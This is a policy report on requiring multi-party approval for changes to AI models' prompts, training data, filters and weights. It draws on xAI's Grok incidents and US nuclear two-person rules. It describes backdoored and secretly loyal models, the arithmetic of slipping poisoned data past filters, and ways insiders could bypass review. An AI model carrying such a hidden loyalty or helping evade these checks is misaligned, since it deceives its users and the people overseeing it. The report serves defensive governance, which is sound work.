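# Multi-party review of changes to an AI model's instructions and training data

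## How a model's behaviour can be changed, and why executives are a special risk

Multi-party review requires two or more authorised people to examine and approve a change to an AI model's behaviour before it takes effect. The rule exists because a company can alter how a widely used model behaves by editing a small amount of text or data, and one person with enough authority may be able to make that edit without colleagues noticing.

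Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. A model's output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and on the text it is given. A company first trains the model on a very large body of writing (pre-training), then trains it further on chosen examples or rewards (fine-tuning). Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during this process and load one of them onto the servers that answer users. Someone can change the model's behaviour at any of these stages.

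### The points of change

| Point of change | Time until it acts | Who normally touches it | What a colleague can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes to hours | One editor, plus any reviewers the company requires | All of the text, though not its effect |
| Model specification | Weeks to months, through training | Many contributors from several departments | All of the text |
| Fine-tuning data and rewards | The next model update | The teams that train the model | Single examples, seldom the combined effect |
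| Data filters | The next training run | A few specialists | The filter's code, but not easily what it lets through |
| Weights in service | Hours to days | Staff with deployment rights | Nothing by reading, though a fingerprint of the file can confirm which model it is |

AI companies publish little about who is allowed to make each change, so the third column is based partly on their descriptions of the work.

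The system prompt is text the developer gives a model before the user's message. Editing it requires no training, so it is the quickest way for a company to change a model's behaviour. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released a new system prompt late on a Sunday night to soften the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

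Any colleague can read a system prompt, but predicting its effect is harder. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added two sentences to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant. They capped the text between steps at 25 words and final answers at 100, unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop. The company withdrew the sentences on 20 April and promised to test every later prompt change broadly. The initial testing missed the problem even though the addition was short and nobody had hidden anything. A reviewer would find harm harder to detect if a colleague were concealing the purpose of an edit.

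A model specification is a document that states how a model should behave and that the company uses to guide training. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. Editing either document has little effect until training changes the model's weights to reflect the edit. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the text is roughly zero to three months ahead of the present and that training may lag behind it. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reported that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, including to produce synthetic data (examples that a model writes) and to rank responses.

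That delay gives reviewers time, but an edit has wide effects. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, and Anthropic aims to keep all other guidance and training consistent with it. Changing one sentence could therefore justify changes to many training sets, and a reviewer who checked each set against the altered constitution would find nothing wrong.

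More people are involved in writing a specification than in any other way of changing a model's behaviour. Anyone at OpenAI may propose an edit, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. Anthropic names two lead authors of its constitution and thanks many contributors, but *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* points out that the company has not said who is in charge of changes or who must approve them.

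In OpenAI's account, engineers fine-tune a model by first training it on ideal responses, then having it answer prompts, scoring the answers and adjusting the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The choice of scores, and how much each one counts, shapes the model's behaviour. The flattering version of GPT-4o came out of several adjustments, including a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each adjustment had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. A reviewer who assessed the adjustments only one at a time would have missed this combined effect.

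Deliberate tampering at this stage is even harder to see. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, note that most fine-tuning data comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access. Someone with that access can study the company's filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that this data gets less strict vetting than text from the public internet, where companies expect attacks. A colleague could read every example and find nothing to object to, because a model can learn behaviour by generalising. In research that Banerjee and Aarne cite, a model learned both a hidden trigger and the behaviour it sets off, although neither appeared anywhere in the training data.

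Data filters are programs that remove unwanted or malicious material before training. An insider can swap a good filter for a worse one, or interfere with a filter's development so that it never works well. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate the effect with a calculation based on an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic used 250 documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. The documents contained about 287,000 tokens, the word fragments from which models learn. If a filter catches 99.9% of malicious text, the attacker must supply 287 million tokens for 287,000 to get through. If it catches 99%, the attacker needs about 29 million, so a loss of less than one percentage point in accuracy cuts the text required by a factor of ten. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion weights, so the 287,000 figure may not hold for much larger models, but the tenfold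 ratio does not depend on it.

Few people may understand the filters well enough to notice tampering. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing the work among teams so that no insider knows the whole pipeline. They concede that this concentrates power among the few researchers who do know it.

Finally, an attacker can train a different model separately and put its weights into service in place of the approved ones. Nobody can judge a file of billions of numbers by reading it, but a colleague can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the approved checkpoint. This shows whether the two files are the same, but not whether the approved model was sound.

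These points also interact. Banerjee and Aarne observe that a malicious system prompt could contain the password for a backdoor that someone trained into the model earlier. The reviewer of the prompt might see only an odd phrase, and the reviewer of the training data might never see the prompt.

### Integrity and secrecy

Information security has three aims. Confidentiality keeps sensitive material from people who should not have it, availability keeps systems running, and integrity keeps data and systems authentic and uncorrupted. For AI, Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a model's outputs or behaviour.

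A company can have either confidentiality or integrity without the other. It may publish a model's weights for anyone to download and still let users verify that their copy is authentic. Or it may guard the weights so well that no foreign intelligence service could steal them, while an engineer inside the company changes how the model behaves. Measures that protect secrets can even weaken integrity, because excluding people from a project leaves fewer who might notice a change.

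Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has received the least attention of the three. Outages cost revenue, so companies work to prevent them, and theft of weights has its own published threat model and defences. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for tampering.

Their definition covers only secret or unauthorised changes, so it leaves out a harmful change that the head of a company orders openly and through the proper channels.

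### Models loyal to a leader

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) gives the fullest argument for worrying about rulers and executives. It starts from the premise that they have always needed soldiers, officials and employees to carry out their orders, and that these people can refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. Advanced AI could replace them with systems that do none of these things.

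The replacement could happen openly and without breaking any rules. A company might build a model to do the work of senior engineers and train it to follow any legal instruction. In one of Forethought's scenarios, some engineers ask for further ethical limits, but management persuades the company that these would harm productivity. The company then has an AI workforce that will carry out unethical orders if they are legal, including an order to make the next model secretly favour the chief executive.

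A model of the second kind would appear to serve everyone while advancing one person's interests. An executive could direct obedient AI systems to build it, and that model could then pass the same disposition to its successors. Governments and armed forces might eventually use such systems. Davidson and his co-authors consider executives at leading AI projects the most likely to benefit, because they already hold great power over their companies and could demand access that others lack.

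The argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, as its authors acknowledge. They also thought that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult at that time, because it took a lot of technical work. Companies were therefore relying on the number of people such a project needed, a safeguard nobody had designed. Automation reduces that number. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who reported that AI wrote all of his code contributions in December 2025. A rule requiring multi-party review would restore some of the witnesses that automation removes.

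Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without this being disclosed to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile state, an executive or another powerful actor. As Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises it, the definition also requires that someone intentionally made the model behave this way. It therefore excludes a model that favours its maker because of what it learned from public text.

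Secret loyalties vary along two dimensions. The first, activation breadth, is the range of situations in which the loyalty operates. A narrow loyalty operates only when a trigger chosen by the attacker appears, such as a password, while under the broadest the model continually judges whether the situation offers an opening. The second, action-space breadth, is the range of things the model can then do, from one action fixed in advance to whatever it judges most useful to the principal. A coding model that inserts a particular security flaw whenever it meets a particular phrase is narrow on both dimensions. A model that advises a government and biases its recommendations towards one company's interests, in whatever way suits the occasion, is broad on both.

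Researchers have built only part of this range. Lamerton and Roger trained narrow loyalties into small models, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports low detection rates for auditors who could only question the models. Broad loyalties may be hard to instil reliably. OpenAI admits that its own training sometimes generalises in ways it did not intend, and an attacker would have the same problem and less freedom to test the result.

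### What sets executives apart from other insiders

Banerjee and Aarne give three reasons why executives pose a different problem from the disgruntled employees and foreign recruits that security programmes usually focus on. Senior leaders often have authority to override security controls. They can justify unusual access as a business need, so a request that would raise an alarm from a junior engineer looks routine. They may also influence the internal reviews of their own actions. Someone who reports to an executive has a reason to approve that executive's requests.

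Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous. The parallel is loose for Theranos and Enron, which deceived investors about a product and about accounts. Volkswagen is a closer parallel because its cars had software that detected emissions tests and ran the engine differently during them, much as a narrow backdoor stays inactive during evaluation.

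Executives are not necessarily the most likely attackers. Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states first and rate insiders as moderately likely. They also warn about junior researchers, who work directly with training data and weights and whose actions attract less notice than an executive's. The law may not reliably deter executives or junior researchers. American espionage law clearly covers an insider working for a foreign government, but to Banerjee and Aarne's knowledge, no court has tested how computer-fraud law applies to employees who subvert a model using their legitimate access.

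To guard against any insider, they recommend that several people authorise each model deployment, dataset change and filter update. Forethought adds that security must withstand "even the most senior insiders" and proposes that several people review all code used to develop a model.

### Three cases

What such a rule can achieve depends on who is making the change and whether that person needs to hide it.

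One risk is an employee who acts without permission, for instance by editing the system prompt alone at night. xAI gave this kind of explanation in 2025 for changes to the instructions of its chatbot Grok. Multi-party review can stop such an employee if the software that publishes changes rejects any that lack the required approvals. A written policy alone prohibits the edit but does not prevent it. For fine-tuning data, even the software check may fail, because approvers can sign off on examples whose effect they cannot see. Review then leaves investigators a record of who submitted and approved the data.

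An executive acting secretly has more ways to get a change past review. He can use an override, pressure an approver, or ask a loyal engineer to make the change under an innocent description. If the review rule also applies to him, each of these either involves another person, who may refuse or report him, or leaves a record in a log that others read. Review is therefore more likely to expose him than to block him, and exposure may be enough to stop him because his plan depends on secrecy. Review will not expose him if he has an override that leaves no record, or if the approvers do not understand the change well enough to see whom it serves.

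An executive who openly orders a change is the hardest case for review. The order is usually innocent, since deciding how a product behaves is part of running a company. Internal review can do little to stop it, because the executive can argue for the change, replace the approvers or abolish the rule. Even when nobody has bad intent, reviewers who only advise can be overruled. Before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because of good test results and positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

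When an executive orders a change openly, review can still record who is responsible and require someone to sign the order or refuse. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a company writes into its model specification, but outsiders must first learn of them. Published commitments give approvers something firmer to cite than their own opinion. OpenAI, for example, has pledged never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. An executive there who ordered this would be asking each approver to sign off on breaking that pledge.

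## What happened when Grok's instructions were changed

Twice in 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced that someone had altered the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without permission. Grok answers questions on its own website and replies publicly to users of X, Musk's social network, so people outside the company tend to notice when its answers change. More problems followed in July 2025. These incidents left an unusually full public record of how changes to a chatbot's instructions go wrong.

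| Episode | Who made the change | How outsiders noticed | How long it lasted | Control that would have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025: an instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | One employee, according to xAI | A user posted screenshots of the prompt | About a week at most | A second approval, enforced by software |
| May 2025: replies about "white genocide" | Someone xAI did not name | Irrelevant public replies | Several hours | An approval step that nobody can bypass |
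| June and July 2025: political answers move right | Unnamed xAI staff, after Musk promised fixes | Published prompts and changed answers | Weeks, with reversals | Outside testing; internal review would probably have given way |
| July 2025: antisemitic replies | Someone xAI did not name | Public replies | 16 hours | A test of everything the model reads, before release |
| July 2025: Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions | Apparently nobody | Users read the model's displayed reasoning | About six days from launch | Tests of the new model's behaviour before launch |

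### Two edits without permission

In February 2025, about a week after xAI released its model Grok 3, a user who posts as Wyatt Walls published screenshots of the system prompt, which included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who led its engineering, confirmed that the line was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he wrote that an employee had added it, believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Musk "was not involved at any point", he added, and xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

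The instruction and its removal are established, but the only evidence of who added it, and why, is Babuschkin's word. VentureBeat reported doubts about his account at the time. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review, and another user replied that of course they could not and that Babuschkin was doing damage control. If Babuschkin's account was true, one employee could decide alone what Grok told the public about the company's owner; otherwise, the company was hiding who had given the order. A record of who submitted and approved the line would have settled the question, but xAI published none.

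Babuschkin thought the episode reflected well on xAI because the company had let Grok reveal its prompt, a user had read it, and the line was removed. "The system is working as it should," he wrote. But the instruction was already shaping answers by then, and it was found only because someone outside the company happened to look.

The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok's account on X began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a baseball player's salary or the new name of a streaming service. The broadcaster CNBC got the same kind of reply when it questioned Grok. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted.

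xAI gave its explanation late the next day. Someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and the company's code review process "was circumvented in this incident". So by May xAI did have a review process, and it had failed to stop the edit. xAI did not explain how. The person might have used an emergency override, had direct access to the live system, or persuaded a colleague to approve the change unread, and each of these would need a different repair.

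xAI also did not name the person who made the edit. Some people suspected Musk, who grew up in South Africa and often shares claims that white people there suffer disproportionate violence. Platformer noted that he posted several more such claims afterward. This is a reason to ask whether he was involved, but no public evidence shows that he made or ordered the edit.

xAI promised three remedies, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* set out. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share files and where every edit to them stays visible. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed. Only the added checks could stop an edit before it reached users, and xAI released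 no details of them, such as how many people must approve a change or whether the rule applies to Musk. A night team might have cut short an edit made at 3:15 in the morning.

### Changes that followed Musk's complaints

The company disowned the edit in both of those cases, but in the summer of 2025 Musk publicly promised changes. In June, after a user complained that Grok had described right-wing violence in America as tending to be deadlier, Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and said he would fix it. On another occasion, a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk wrote that he would "fix that by morning". According to WBUR (2025), Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a concern that Musk promotes.

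On 6 or 7 July (accounts differ), xAI changed Grok's prompt. In an earlier version, xAI had warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream media. In the new one, it told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, traced a rightward turn in Grok's answers to these lines. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported his finding in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* but considered it unclear whether Musk was behind the changes.

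The New York Times later tested how the edits changed Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They did this through xAI's API, using system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. Under the July prompt, it replied that the data pointed to more violent incidents on the left.

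By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the prompt had a limited effect. The reporters also tested a version that xAI sells to businesses without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which is good evidence that the slant came from the prompt rather than the training.

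The test cannot establish who chose the wording. The order of Musk's complaints and the edits suggests that he may have directed some of them, and his promises to fix particular answers are the strongest evidence that he did, though not proof. If he did, these were open orders from the head of the company, and requiring a second person's approval would probably have recorded them without changing them. The pressure may have continued, though the evidence for this is one unnamed former employee's account. *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reports that this person told The Verge in February 2026 that Musk was "actively" trying to make Grok "more unhinged". That week, at least 11 engineers and two co-founders announced that they were leaving xAI, which Musk's rocket company SpaceX was acquiring.

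### The antisemitic replies

On 8 July 2025, a day or two after the new prompt appeared, Grok's account on X praised Adolf Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". The account stopped replying that evening, but people could still use the chatbot privately.

Many observers blamed the new line about politically incorrect claims. In an apology posted late that Friday, xAI instead blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which it said was independent of the language model and had been active for 16 hours. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the apology. By this account, the model's weights had not changed, and the fault lay in software that ran before the model wrote its reply. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said the update had introduced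 "deprecated code", meaning code marked as obsolete. The code made Grok draw on existing posts by X users, including extremist ones. xAI removed it, restructured the system and promised to publish the bot's new prompt.

xAI also quoted some of the instructions it held responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this sentence appeared nowhere in the history of the prompts xAI had published. Less than two months after promising to show the public its prompts, the company had run its most visible bot on instructions that the public copy lacked. Willison noted that xAI updated the copy by hand, and he suggested that it should instead update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

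Both sets of instructions may have contributed. xAI blamed the obsolete code in its statement, but it also removed the "politically incorrect" line from Grok 3's published prompt, apparently in response to the scandal, and restored it on 15 July. No public test has separated their effects.

xAI did not call this update unauthorised, and it named nobody. The update may therefore have passed whatever checks the company had added in May. An approver who read only the official prompt would have seen nothing of the obsolete instructions. To catch them, someone had to examine the complete text that reached the model, after all the software had added its parts, and test the bot on it before release.

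### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, on the evening of 9 July. It did not publish a system card, the technical description that AI companies usually provide with a new model. Within two days users noticed that the model sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering a controversial question.

Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. The displayed summary of its reasoning showed that it searched the web for Musk's stance, then X for his posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. Its stated reason was that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". It answered "Israel".

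Willison found no instruction to follow Musk when he asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, and the system prompt called for sources representing all sides. His best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so searched for Musk's views when a user asked for its own opinion. Consistent with this guess, Grok wrote a long comparison of the two sides when he asked whom "one" should support. Results also varied between runs. Another user saw the model search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine".

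On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation as Willison. It added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* appears to refer to this case when it cites an unnamed model that "systematically" consulted a specific individual's views. "Systematically" is rather strong, since the behaviour changed when a pronoun in the question changed. No public evidence shows that anyone at xAI planted the behaviour deliberately. If Willison and xAI's account is right, no edit caused the problem, so multi-party review of edits could not have caught it. Asking the finished model political questions before launch could have revealed it.

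### What publishing the prompts achieved

In November 2025 xAI was still more open about its prompts than most of its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers published no system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps and logged changes to them, but left out the descriptions of the model's tools. xAI published the prompts for Grok's website, its bot on X and a feature that explains posts, along with text that xAI inserts when other companies use its models.

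Because Grok's instructions were published, Hansen could connect a change in its answers with particular sentences, and reporters could run old prompts side by side. In January 2026, when Grok was producing many sexualised images of women and children, reporters could also read its safety instructions. According to a summary of Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, the instructions forbade help with requests clearly intended to produce child abuse material. They also told the model to assume good intent, and stated that the words "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor.

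Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing xAI over fake sexualised images of her. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that her lawyers rely on a prompt that told Grok it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". The quoted instructions came from publicly posted text. Her claim also alleges that xAI weakened its safety filters, a change that readers could not have found in a prompt.

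Publishing xAI's safety guidelines did not prevent the harm. The company had last updated them two months before the January reports, so the troubling passages had apparently been public for that long. Unlike a member of the public, who can complain about a bad instruction after spotting it, an approver has a duty to read the instruction and can refuse to let it take effect.

Outsiders also need the public copy to be current. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an undated page from a site that tracks software projects, lists xAI's last change to its collection as six months old and marks the project inactive. The prompts may have stayed the same for that long, but the public copy had probably gone stale, since xAI had rewritten them several times in July 2025 alone. xAI also stopped reviewing edits to Grokipedia, its AI-written encyclopedia, in April 2026 without announcing it. *Grokipedia Stopped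 Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) disclosed this in August.

Even a current copy of a model's instructions covers only the text a company chooses to include. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website had accidentally exposed the prompts for several of its personas. One instructed the chatbot to convince users that conspiracy theories are true. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* described internal documents that advised the people who label xAI's training data to mark examples of "woke ideology". If that labelling shifted the model's politics, nobody could find out by reading its instructions.

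A later privacy scandal exposed a similar gap between what xAI published and what it actually ran. In July 2026 users discovered that Grok Build, xAI's programming assistant, was uploading entire folders to the company's storage. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) describes one user's report that it had uploaded a password database, photographs and documents. xAI disabled the uploads and published the tool's code, which still contained the upload feature, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026). A setting on xAI's servers kept the feature off. The company could in principle turn it back on without sending users an update, and the published code would look the same.

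By October 2026, even the model's identity was uncertain. Constantin (2026) reported in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* that Musk had announced a product called Grok Bot, which would use models from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Different models can answer the same prompt differently, so a reader would also need to know which model received it.

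xAI's formal safety commitments do not fill these gaps. In the risk framework that xAI (2025) issued in August 2025, three months after promising to publish its prompts, the list of information it may make public leaves them out. The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 counts insiders among the threats that its security must address, and limits access according to each person's role. It also relies on system prompts to make its models refuse dangerous requests. Yet it does not state who must approve a change to one, and it contains no promise to publish them. Under the December 2025 version, xAI (2025) let employees report departures from the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. An employee who saw a colleague bypass prompt review would have had trouble using that channel, because the framework contained no prompt review rule to break.

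## What two-person control of nuclear weapons requires, and whom it binds

People who handle American nuclear weapons work under the kind of rule that xAI's framework lacked. Under its two-person concept, also known as the two-person rule, the US Air Force does not let anyone, with few exceptions, be alone with a nuclear weapon or with certain parts and software of the system that carries it. The Air Force also specifies in detail who counts as the second person.

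The current requirements are in chapter 5 of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020, amended 2022). "Surety" is the military's term for the safety, security and control of the weapons. The higher-level policy is the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (January 2026). *Nuclear Surety Standards* (February 2026), which sets local rules for Spangdahlem Air Base in Germany, makes safety staff responsible for compliance with chapter 5.

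The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) set the goal that nobody acting alone could do anything wrong or unauthorised to a weapon. The 2020 instruction that replaced it aims only to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such acts. Under the newer aim, someone may occasionally get the chance to act alone, and control depends partly on a colleague noticing.

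### Who counts as the second person

A team needs at least two people, each of whom must meet five requirements. Each requirement suggests a question about changes to an AI model.

| Requirement for each team member | Question about a model change |
|---|---|
| Holds a current certificate of personal reliability | Has anyone checked whether the approver is trustworthy and free of pressure? |
| Knows the surety requirements of the task | Does the approver know which rules this change must satisfy? |
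| Can promptly detect a wrong or unauthorised act | Could the approver recognise a harmful edit before it reaches users? |
| Has completed surety training | Has the approver practised on examples of harmful changes? |
| Has been designated for the task | Did the company name the approver, or did the author pick a willing colleague? |

Of these requirements, the ability to detect a wrong act is the hardest to apply to changes in an AI model. Weapons technicians work from checklists, and the Air Force requires them to perform, exactly as written, the steps that protect a weapon's safety features, so the second person can compare a colleague's actions with the checklist. Someone reviewing a new system prompt has no correct version to compare it with. Anthropic's staff could read every word of their addition to Claude Code's prompt and still did not foresee the damage. An approver of model changes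 therefore needs test results as well as the text.

The reliability check is more thorough than most employers' vetting. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, officials run a security investigation and a medical screening, read the candidate's personnel file, verify qualifications and interview the candidate. They reassess people periodically and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard. Each person must also take a training course and score at least 80% on a closed-book test before working with the weapons, then repeat the course every 15 months.

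This screening is meant to identify people who are unfit for the work in general, so it would not pick out an honest engineer whose promotion depends on the person whose edit he is approving. Other provisions deal with independence more directly. Guards who control entry to a protected area cannot form a team with someone inside it, and two people with only interim certificates cannot form a team at all. The people who store and account for security seals must not install them. A company could adopt this separation of jobs without the medical screening.

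The Air Force also bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access, which covers Energy Department information on how someone might set off a nuclear weapon without authority, from serving on a team that could give access to one. An AI company would find this rule difficult to copy, because the researcher who knows best how to slip a backdoor past the data filters may also be the only colleague able to recognise one. The Air Force can exclude people with this knowledge because a technician can see that a colleague has departed from the checklist without understanding every possible attack.

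### Opportunity as the test of a violation

The U.S. Air Force designates no-lone zones, where at least two authorised people must be present. Staff must report a violation if they find that a lone individual in such a zone has had the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon, its system or a critical component. The Air Force defines opportunity as "the time and physical proximity needed" to do so. Staff must report the violation even without proof that the person touched anything or intended to.

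Under this test, a team member may go into a lavatory inside the zone, out of the others' sight, if nothing in there gives access to the weapon and the others know where he is. A momentary breach does not count as a violation if no one had the chance to do anything wrong.

For an AI model, access rights take the place of physical proximity, so what matters is who can change the live system prompt without a second person's agreement. If Babuschkin's account of the February 2025 edit to Grok was accurate, xAI would have failed the Air Force's test even before the edit, because the employee could already publish it alone. An administrator who can switch off the approval check has the same opportunity, even if he has never used it. A company that only checks its logs for unauthorised edits will miss people who have this access but haven't yet used it.

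When two-person control of a critical component lapses, the Air Force requires staff to verify again that the component works as certified. The equivalent for an AI company would be to compare the running prompt and weights with the approved copies whenever one person has had sole access, even if there is no reason to suspect that person.

### Seals, keys and coded locks

Keeping two people beside every weapon at all hours would be expensive, so the Air Force relies partly on locks and seals. One approved way to store a critical component is in a vault inside a no-lone zone. Each entrance has two padlocks, and no one person can open both. Alarms signal a separate post that is always staffed.

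Seals reveal tampering but don't prevent it. A numbered wire seal on a switch or panel breaks if someone moves the part. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires a two-person team to inspect the seals on launch equipment for the Minuteman III, America's land-based nuclear missile, at every crew change, or every 24 hours if the crew has not changed. If all the seals on a component are broken or in doubt, two people must guard it until they have restored the seals, and the Air Force investigates. A signed change log could reveal tampering with a model in the same way, but only if someone checks it on a schedule and someone other than the approvers keeps it.

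The best-known part of the system is the pair of launch keys. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, explains that American missile silos have required two people to turn keys within a short time of each other, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. The Titan II, a Cold War missile, used this arrangement. The few metres between the switches kept even someone willing to break the rule from turning both keys alone. For a prompt, the software that publishes changes has to stop one person from supplying both approvals by logging into two accounts.

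Both officers on duty in a Minuteman launch centre must also authenticate an order before they send a launch command. At least two launch centres must monitor each missile and be able to block its launch. If only one centre sends a launch command, a timer delays the launch by at least 30 minutes so that the others have a chance to notice the command and cancel it. A similar delay would suit many model changes, because waiting does little harm when an edit is not urgent. A company could publish a proposed edit internally and let any of several people stop it before it took effect.

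A permissive action link is a coded lock in or attached to a nuclear weapon system that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Missile crews also need a launch code, which reaches them from outside once the president has authorised use. Two officers who conspired would therefore still lack a code they needed. The Department of Defense's 1996 manual *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* described coded locks as delaying deliberate unauthorised acts, which is a weaker claim than saying they make such acts impossible. A company can similarly ask whether two colluding approvers would still need a key that a different department holds.

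### How the Air Force approves missile software

Of the things nuclear weapons rules cover, software is the closest parallel to a language model. Under Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2026), an independent contractor can analyse critical software while the developer is still writing it. The contractor's only task is to ensure that the software cannot contribute to a nuclear safety violation, such as an unauthorised launch or a weapon delivered outside its target area. The Air Force Safety Center then decides whether the software meets the certification requirements.

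After a "bit-for-bit comparison" of the software, the government places it under two-person control until someone decertifies or destroys it. The command's operations and safety offices both have final approval authority over sending it to the field, and missile units check the delivered version against official registries. A crew that loads the wrong version must replace it as soon as possible and report the incident. Under the instruction, units should also consider taking the affected missile off alert until an investigation is complete.

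The comparison step transfers well to AI, since a company can compare hashes of a model's weights. The analysis is harder to transfer. Engineers write missile software to a specification, so an analyst can look for functions that nobody asked for, including malicious ones, but a model's weights contain no list of functions to inspect. When new equipment or software for nuclear weapons does not need a full safety study, the developer submits a safety evaluation at least 60 days before the certification is due, whereas an AI company may want to change a prompt within hours.

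In December 2024, the Department of Defense announced in *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the four basic surety standards now took account of digital threats. The standards had not changed substantively since 1960.

### Emergencies

Air Force staff may depart from the two-person concept when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security, but they must report the event. War exercises do not count as emergencies. A commander may also depart from a specific missile safety rule in an emergency, but must report it as soon as practical. Even in an emergency, nobody may use a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

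The exception therefore loosens the rules for protecting a weapon but not for firing it. A similar exception for AI would let one person acting alone withdraw a harmful prompt or restore an approved earlier version, but not deploy new instructions.

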